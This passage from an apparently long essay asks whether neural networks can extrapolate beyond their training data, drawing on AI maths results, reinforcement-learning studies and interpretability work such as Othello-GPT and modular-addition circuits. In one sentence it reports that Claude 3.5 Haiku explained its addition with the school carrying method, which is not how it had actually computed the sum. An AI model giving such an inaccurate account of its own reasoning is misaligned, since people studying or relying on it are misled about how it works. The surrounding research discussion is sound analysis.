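or about once in 29 billion attempts. If the model can first split the proof into five lemmas of four steps each, and can check each lemma separately, a lemma succeeds with probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. It takes about 123 attempts on average, so all five take about 617. Every step was familiar, but the whole proof may resemble nothing in the training data.

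Lean can confirm that each lemma is true, but it cannot show whether the five lemmas are the right ones to try. The model has to choose useful lemmas and propose good moves for proving them. If it chose blindly from 1,000 possible moves at each step, even a four-step lemma would take about a trillion attempts. So search and checking let the model prove more with what it has learned, but they cannot replace that learning.

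The amount of search can vary widely. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from many models running in parallel for three and a half days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate at very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That is still enough text for one agent to try and discard many ideas. Most of the 372 results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, where a search for a single object might have been enough.

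Reinforcement learning uses the checker's verdicts to change the model. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model answers problem *x* with solution *y*, and let the reward *r*(*y*) be 1 if *y* passes and 0 if it fails. In the simplest version, training moves the weights θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The model learns only from solutions that pass, and each one makes it more likely to produce that solution again. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, for example, 64 attempts have a 6.2% chance of including a success.

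The effect builds up over many problems. Suppose a new problem needs two techniques, and the model applies each correctly 1% of the time. If the two are independent, it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts. If training on simpler problems that each need one of the techniques raises both rates to 50%, the model solves the harder problem once in four attempts. Its solution, which no person wrote, then becomes a training example. The transformer that taught itself to add 100-digit numbers extended its range in much the same way.

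The training distribution therefore changes during training, partly because of what the model has already done. Anyone who claims that networks fail outside their training distribution has to specify which distribution they mean. The final distribution may cover problems that the original human text did not, but only because the model solved some of them before being trained on their solutions.

The checker also provides information that the original examples lack. Aguilar and colleagues showed that examples from one range cannot distinguish functions that agree there and differ elsewhere. In mathematics, the axioms determine whether a proof is valid, however unusual it is, and Lean checks proofs against them. ARC-AGI-3 also gives feedback, because a player can test a guess about the rules by making a move. A network trained on a sine wave only between −5 and 5 gets no such feedback on its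 prediction at 15. Success on open problems therefore gives little reason to expect correct extrapolation where no one can check the answer.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by their pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If *c* out of *n* sampled attempts are correct, the usual estimate is

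$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* are all wrong. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

They found that the trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when *k* was large. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

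| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

Training has made the model much better at solving problem A but almost unable to solve problem B. Yue, Chen and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has, and can narrow their range. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the base model could solve.

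With large *k*, pass@k can also count lucky guesses as successes. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including it. Yue, Chen and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, and found valid solutions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that measure, the trained model kept an advantage at large *k*.

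Other replies changed how the models were trained. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual operations on strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model went on to solve problems that combined more than two. Training a model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this ability. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained on shifted and rotated letters had also learned by imitation, so the training method may partly explain why they failed to combine the two operations.

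*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) suggests why studies disagree. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended what a model could do when the problems were slightly harder than those it could already solve. This fits the mechanism described above, since the model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails.

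The difference between adding and sharpening is also partly a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in principle a base model could produce any proof. If reinforcement learning raises the probability of a proof from one in a trillion to one in ten, it has sharpened something the base model could already do, but no one would have seen the base model do it. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested fairly small models with up to about a thousand attempts, so their experiments don't show that the much larger systems of 2026 are limited to what their base models could find in practice.

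### Three readings of the evidence

Some people think these results recombine ideas already covered by the training data. GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 1196 used Markov chains, a standard tool from probability theory. Tao said it revealed a previously undescribed connection between that theory and the structure of whole numbers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* concludes that new knowledge can be hidden within known data. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) observes that many of OpenAI's October papers combine ideas from distant fields, drawing on more knowledge than any one person has. One of those papers shows that the zeta function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes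 its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

This description of the proofs may well be right, but it doesn't make them interpolation in Hasson and colleagues' sense. If mathematics had 10,000 standard techniques, there would be about 170 billion ways to choose three of them. Broad training data can cover the individual techniques, but no training set could densely sample the combinations. Using a new combination correctly is compositional generalisation. Human mathematicians also build on known techniques, as Alpöge did with Stepanov's.

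Another reading is that the whole system extrapolates, while a single forward pass of the network (one calculation from input to next token) does not. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, took a similar view of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. He argued that earlier language models could only fetch and apply stored patterns, and that o3 seemed to go beyond this by searching through chains of reasoning while working on a problem. Hasson and colleagues could accept this reading, since they think that slow, deliberate thought arises from direct-fit networks. The large effect of the harness on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score shows that performance depends on more than the network's weights.

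Individual forward passes must also contribute to the system's success. Halfway through a new proof, the network's input is a text nobody has written before, and the network still has to assign a reasonable probability to a useful next step. Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on how close the partial proof is to the training data, in whatever representation the network uses. The system's success doesn't show that each pass stays close to familiar inputs.

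The third reading is that the results refute the original claim. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and recalls that people mocked them a few years ago because they could not multiply numbers consistently. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits the 372 results with "clever new ideas". Neither remark is about the direct-fit argument in particular, but anyone who accepts both will find it hard to argue that systems built on neural networks can only restate their training data.

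That strong version of the claim is no longer tenable. Even if every unformalised October manuscript is wrong, the verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis remains, and Alpöge credits some of its steps to Claude. Narrower claims are still tenable, such as that a network fitted to one stretch of a curve usually continues it wrongly, or that a transformer trained only on short inputs may fail on long ones. Defenders of the direct-fit argument can still say that the network interpolates and the search accounts for the rest, but they then need to show that the individual steps are familiar.

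One test of the recombination reading would be to train a model only on mathematics written before 1969 and see whether it could find Stepanov's method. Another would be to take a model that can solve problem 1196 and retrain it without one field, such as the theory of Markov chains, as researchers removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data. If the retrained model reinvented the missing tool, recombination would be a poor description of what it did. If it failed, but succeeded once a textbook on the subject was restored, the proof had depended on having that field in the training data.

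Researchers could separate the system's contribution from that of a single pass by running the Erdős benchmark with and without the Lean checker, and with different limits on the number of attempts and the length of the reasoning. Success that depended almost entirely on the checker and on long searches would favour the second reading. Researchers could also measure pass@k on the same problems for a model before and after reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses would be much less of a concern than with short numerical answers, because an attempt passes only if the whole proof is valid.

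Outsiders can't do most of this with OpenAI's unreleased model. OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so it is hard to tell how many ideas the model tried and rejected before it found a proof. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. If most of those problems needed a new concept, while the successes combined known ones, that would be good evidence for the recombination reading.

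## Whether the regularities inside a network are abstract features

In 2020, Hasson and colleagues predicted that any rule found inside a network would be a property of its training data, and that the network would not use the rule to extrapolate. A network's correct answers rarely show how it reached them, but researchers have since reverse-engineered several small networks almost completely, and parts of larger ones, so this prediction can now be checked.

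### Encoding, use and validity outside the data

When people say that a network has learned a property, such as where the pieces are on a board, they may mean any of three things. The network may encode the property, so that someone could work it out from the network's internal numbers. It may use the property to produce its output. Or it may still handle the property correctly on inputs unlike its training data.

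A probe tests whether a network's activations encode a property *z*(*x*) of the input *x*. A researcher records the activations *h*(*x*), the outputs of the hidden units, for many inputs and fits a simple function *g* so that *g*(*h*(*x*)) matches *z*(*x*). If *g* also works on new inputs, the activations contain information about *z*, but the network may not use it. For example, if a layer holds two numbers, *u* and *v*, and the network outputs 2*u*, a probe can recover *v* perfectly even though changing *v* never changes the output.

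A flexible probe can also do the computation itself. If a network stores two bits and never compares them, a nonlinear probe can still learn to output whether they differ. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum, can't do this, so its successes are better evidence that the network computed the feature.

Causal interventions test whether the network uses a property that its activations encode. The researcher keeps the input fixed, changes the activations to some *h*′ that encodes a different value *z*′, and runs the rest of the network. If the network uses the property, it should give the correct answer for *z*′. In ablation, a cruder intervention, the researcher deletes the property from the activations and measures how much performance falls. Deleting part of a network can harm its performance generally, so the most convincing interventions produce a specific new answer or show that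 the network still works when everything else is deleted.

Neither method by itself shows that a rule holds outside the training data. That takes new inputs.

### A circuit for modular addition

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Modular addition works the same way, with some number *P* in place of 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 with *P* = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830. Judging by its layer sizes, the transformer had more than 220,000 weights, so it was heavily overparameterised. It soon fitted the training pairs exactly but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as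 grokking.

The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number *n* into cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*P* for some whole number *k*. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. It combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* to get those of their sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

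3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer.

For example, take *P* = 7 and *k* = 1, so that each number is 51.4° further around the circle than the one before. To add 3 and 5, the network places them at 154.3° and 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas give (0.62, 0.78), which is the point at 51.4°, where 1 belongs. The correct answer is indeed 8 − 7 = 1. The scores are:

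| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With *P* = 113 and *k* = 1, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them reliably. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

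Ablations confirmed that the network depends on these waves and little else. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other components lowered it by 70%. In the hidden layer, the sines and cosines of the five frequencies correspond to ten directions. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

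A nearest-neighbour method would fail at this task. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the training pairs most like a new pair (*a*, *b*) share one number with it in the same position, and none of them has the same answer as the new pair. Copying the answer from the reversed pair (*b*, *a*) would work for only about 30% of new pairs, because the rest have no reversed pair in the training set. This network therefore does not fit its examples by the kind of local computation that Hasson and colleagues describe.

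But modular addition is a closed domain. Every number from 0 to 112 occurs in dozens of training pairs, so each test pair is a new combination of numbers from the training set, and there are no larger numbers to test. The circle also suits modular addition because it returns to its starting point. The same circuit, used for ordinary addition, would get 20 + 30 right but give 7 for 60 + 60. The experiment is strong evidence that the network uses a rule and can apply it to new combinations, but it gives no evidence about extrapolation to a wider range.

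A rule can also be hard to recognise, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the network with waves suited to addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so one can multiply 2 by 6 by adding exponents, since 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 5. With waves defined on the exponents, the network's method looks as simple as the one for addition.

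### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board or the rules. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

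Memorising games doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues trained one version without games that began with one of Othello's four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal.

They then looked for the board in the activations. Nonlinear probes could identify which squares held black or white discs, but linear probes did poorly. The nonlinear probes might therefore have computed the board themselves, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also mentions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes succeed if they are trained to identify which discs belong to the player about to move. Let *s* be +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is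 black when *s* × *t* = +1. A linear probe can't multiply, so it can't recover the colours from *s* and *t*. The network did encode the board, but by which player each disc belonged to relative to the current turn, and not by colour as the researchers first expected. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version.

Interventions showed that the network uses this board. When researchers changed the activations so that a disc appeared to belong to the other player, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did this just by adding a vector to the activations. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that some of these interventions produced boards that no ordinary game could reach. The network could not have learned the legal moves for those boards by seeing each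 one in training, so at least part of what it learned holds outside its training data.

A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each for a small part of it. This is consistent with the interventions, since a network can build a board from local rules and then use it. But if the post is right, the network has no general rule for trapping discs and might fail where a local rule is missing.

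Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few examples, and looked at their predictions for other games. A network that uses the board should give the same prediction whenever different moves lead to the same board (respecting boards), and should not treat different boards alike (distinguishing boards). On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares networks first trained to predict Othello moves with those that started from random weights.

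| Network | Respects boards, random start | Respects boards, after Othello | Distinguishes boards, random start | Distinguishes boards, after Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

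After training on Othello, most of the networks were better at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, but all of them were worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, its version was often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

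This result fits the training objective, which rewards information about the board only if it affects the legal moves. The result also limits what the interventions show, because a network can use a board to find legal moves without relying on it for every other task. But random labels are a harsh test, because changing one disc changes a board's label at random, and even a very good encoding of the individual squares gives a network no basis for predicting the new label.

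### Convergence between models

If networks trained on different data developed similar representations, they would probably have learned something more general than the quirks of one dataset. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks do develop similar representations. They measured how much an item's nearest neighbours overlap between two networks. If seven of an image's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both, its score is 0.7. Better vision models overlapped more with one another, and better language models overlapped more with vision models when given captions for the same images. But the highest overlap between language and vision models was only about 0.16.

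In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the size of networks can inflate measures of their similarity. After they corrected for this, similarity in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, but some similarity in which items are neighbours remained.

These studies measure what networks encode, not whether the networks use it. Their results are also compatible with half of Hasson and colleagues' claim, because if many different networks learn the same structure, that structure probably comes from the data or from the world that produced the data.

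### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Large language models may do arithmetic less neatly than a small network trained only for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or an operand with a certain remainder. Each neuron makes answers that fit its pattern more likely, and the right answer usually gets the most support. They call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a general algorithm or a memorised table.

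*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports something similar in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the total at around 92. The other computes the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model's reply described the school method of carrying the 1.

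The last-digit path is quite abstract. The same internal variable was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. This requires adding 36 to 1959, though the text contained no explicit addition problem. Changing the variable also changed the last digit of the model's answers, so the model was using it. However, the tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers say it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

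The last-digit path probably extrapolates better than the path that estimates the sum. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so a table of them, which amounts to modular addition with *P* = 10, is complete and works for whole numbers of any length. The estimate has to be accurate enough for every new size of number, and the last digits can't correct it. A model could get the last digit of a very long sum right and the rest wrong. Calling the paths "heuristics" obscures this difference, since some heuristics are exact rules for part of a problem.

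### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

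In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the forces the network predicted. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and did not depend on distance. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

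That comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network given only positions has little information about that mass, which is part of the formula. This doesn't explain the poor results in our own solar system, where the sample of true forces could have revealed the effect of each planet's mass.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, give two other explanations. One is that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by an unrelated vector, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe explained 86% of the variance in the true coordinate, which leaves too much error to calculate distances accurately.

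The other explanation is that a network can predict an orbit without calculating a force. Planets move in ellipses, as Kepler discovered, so a network that sees many past positions can fit an ellipse and continue it. A network that sees only the last two positions has to do something closer to Newton's calculation,

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)+(\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf a(t),$$

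where **a** is the acceleration due to gravity. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the networks could see. The table shows approximately how much of the variance linear probes could explain.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
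| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

So the network that sees 100 positions also seems to have an abstract description of the orbit, but Kepler's rather than Newton's. Its long forecasts were also more accurate than those of the network that sees only two. But Liu and colleagues used only probes here, which show what the networks encode and not what they use. The probes could read force fairly well from both networks, and the conclusion depends on the gap between 90% and 99.9%. Liu and colleagues also kept the strength of the sun's gravity fixed, which makes force a function of position alone and much easier to encode than in Vafa and colleagues' task. They expect the Newtonian network to do better in unfamiliar situations, but call this speculation.

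Kepler's description is enough to predict more orbits like those in training, but it doesn't supply the forces needed for a new task. The network could therefore have learned a rule and still transferred as poorly as Vafa and colleagues found, since training did little to favour the rule that physicists value most.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to supply such reasons in training. Training a transformer to estimate each planet's angular momentum improved its forecasts of positions, even though it did not use those estimates when forecasting. In a separate experiment with images of pendulums, they had a network learn equations of motion and use them to forecast. Over 400 steps, the error in the angle of a simple pendulum fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But more accurate estimates of a physical quantity did not always lead to better long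 forecasts, so a network can encode a quantity more accurately without making better use of it.

### Fractured representations and recombined patches

Networks with the same output can be organised very differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained by gradient descent to copy the picture. Changing one weight in a Picbreeder network often changed something meaningful, such as how far the skull's mouth was open, whereas in a trained network it tended to distort several parts of the picture at once. The researchers call the trained networks' organisation fractured and entangled, and suggest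 that large models may have this problem too.

The experiment shows that good performance doesn't guarantee well-organised features. It is weaker evidence about large models, because each network was trained to reproduce only one picture. Without examples of the mouth open, training gives the network no incentive to represent the mouth separately from the rest of the skull.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives stronger evidence for recombination. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. If it learned its training objective perfectly, it could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula for what the model generates if it must instead compute each pixel from a small patch around it, without information about where the patch is in the image. The result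 is a mosaic of patches from different training images. For simple convolutional networks trained on small images, the formula predicted individual outputs with a median *r*² of about 0.95. This process is very close to what Hasson and colleagues describe, since new images come from local comparison with past ones.

For a network with attention, which can relate distant parts of an image, the figure fell to about 0.77 on CIFAR-10. Some image generators also learn rules that local patches can't supply. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a generator on pictures of numbers to draw the modular sum of two given numbers. The generator learned periodic features and combined them using the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Local patches are enough to produce plausible texture but not a correct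 sum, because the sum depends on both numbers.

### Tasks built from rules and tasks with matching statistics

Behaviour can also provide evidence about rules if researchers separate a rule from the statistics it produces. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) did this in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, using a game on a 7 by 7 grid of covered tiles. A player has to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. In one set of boards, the red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as symmetry or forming a rectangle. For each rule, the researchers also made boards with similar statistics that did not follow the rule. To make these, they trained a network to predict a missing tile from the others, then started from random boards and repeatedly redrew each tile according to the network's predictions.

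On average, people did better on the boards that followed rules, while all four types of network did better on the boards with matching statistics. However, the main network did better with the rule for rectangles and crosses, and people did no better with the rule for symmetry. The network also sometimes uncovered a tile that had to be blue by symmetry.

The result suggests that these networks relied more on statistics than people did. But the comparison may favour the networks, because another neural network generated the boards that had no rules. Those boards contain patterns that one network learned easily, so they may be easier for other networks too. The 800 human participants, however, had seen symmetrical objects and rectangles all their lives, while the networks had seen only these grids. The researchers acknowledge that training on much larger datasets could give networks the same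 abstractions.

### Whether a learned rule belongs to the data

Hasson and colleagues make a claim about both where rules come from and what they do. Their comparison with evolution shows why the two parts need separate tests. Wings evolved without any understanding of flight, but birds use them to fly. Similarly, a rule can arise without anyone intending it and still determine a network's output.

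Intervention experiments show that at least some networks use the rules they contain. Removing the modular-addition network's five frequencies makes it fail, while removing the rest improves its performance. Othello-GPT changes its predicted moves when researchers change its internal representation of the board. These experiments don't show that every variable that can be read from a network has a function, and Hasson and colleagues are right to warn against assuming so. They did not intervene on their own sine network, so it is unknown whether it used anything like a sine within its training range.

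The claim about origin is partly right, since training on multiplication would have given Nanda and colleagues' network a different rule. But the data alone don't determine which rule a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings can lead to different circuits on the same addition task. Nanda and colleagues' network did not learn to generalise without weight decay (a steady pressure towards smaller weights) or another regulariser. Liu and colleagues' networks learned from the same kind of orbits, but how much of the past they were given affected whether they encoded force or ellipses more precisely.

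This evidence weakens the claim that networks don't use their rules to extrapolate, but doesn't refute it. Othello-GPT handled an opening it had never seen and boards that can't occur in play, which is more than interpolation between games. But those boards still had 64 squares and the usual discs. Modular addition has a fixed set of inputs, so there is nothing beyond them to extrapolate to, and what the orbit network learned did not carry over to forces. A more direct test would be to train a transformer that can add longer numbers than it saw in training, then change its internal variables while it adds them. If changing a carried digit changed the long answer correctly, the network would be using a learned rule to extrapolate.

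### What philosophers mean by abstraction

People who doubt that networks have abstract features often contrast such features with regularities in the data, as Jo and Bengio did when they attributed their networks' errors to surface statistics. The philosopher Cameron Buckner offers a different view in *Empiricism without magic* (2018). He starts from an old puzzle about how anyone could form a general idea of a triangle from particular triangles, when the idea can't be both equilateral and scalene. He answers that a mind or network can transform its inputs step by step until differences that don't matter for the category, such as position, size and angle, have little effect.

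Convolutional networks form abstract features by alternating two operations. One detects a pattern, such as an edge, at each place in an image. The other, called pooling, keeps the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact location. After several rounds, many different images of triangles produce similar activations. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. On his account, the network gets its abstract features from regularities in its data, so learning regularities doesn't rule out learning abstract features.

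A network's internal state can carry information about a regularity in the data and also affect what the network does. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a state of the thermometer, but it is informative because it follows the temperature of the air. If the thermometer controls a heater, the height also has effects of its own. In lists of Othello moves, the arrangement of discs is a regularity because it determines which moves can come next, and it is also a variable that Othello-GPT encodes and uses.

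Philosophers disagree more about what to conclude from this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as a good example of a model that keeps track of a changing world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction, but denies that this shows a wider ability to form new representations. It also cites Gupta and Pruthi (2025), who ask whether representing a system's states is enough to grasp an explanation of it. The orbit experiments give some reason to ask this, since Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing why it would be there.

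On Buckner's account, a feature can be abstract in some respects and not in others, depending on which changes leave it the same. Othello-GPT's board variable stays much the same when different moves lead to the same position, but it applies only to a board of 64 squares. Claude uses the same last-digit variable in a plain sum and in working out a journal's publication date. The texture of an elephant's skin is also slightly abstract, because it looks the same anywhere on the animal, but it doesn't help in recognising a line drawing of an elephant.
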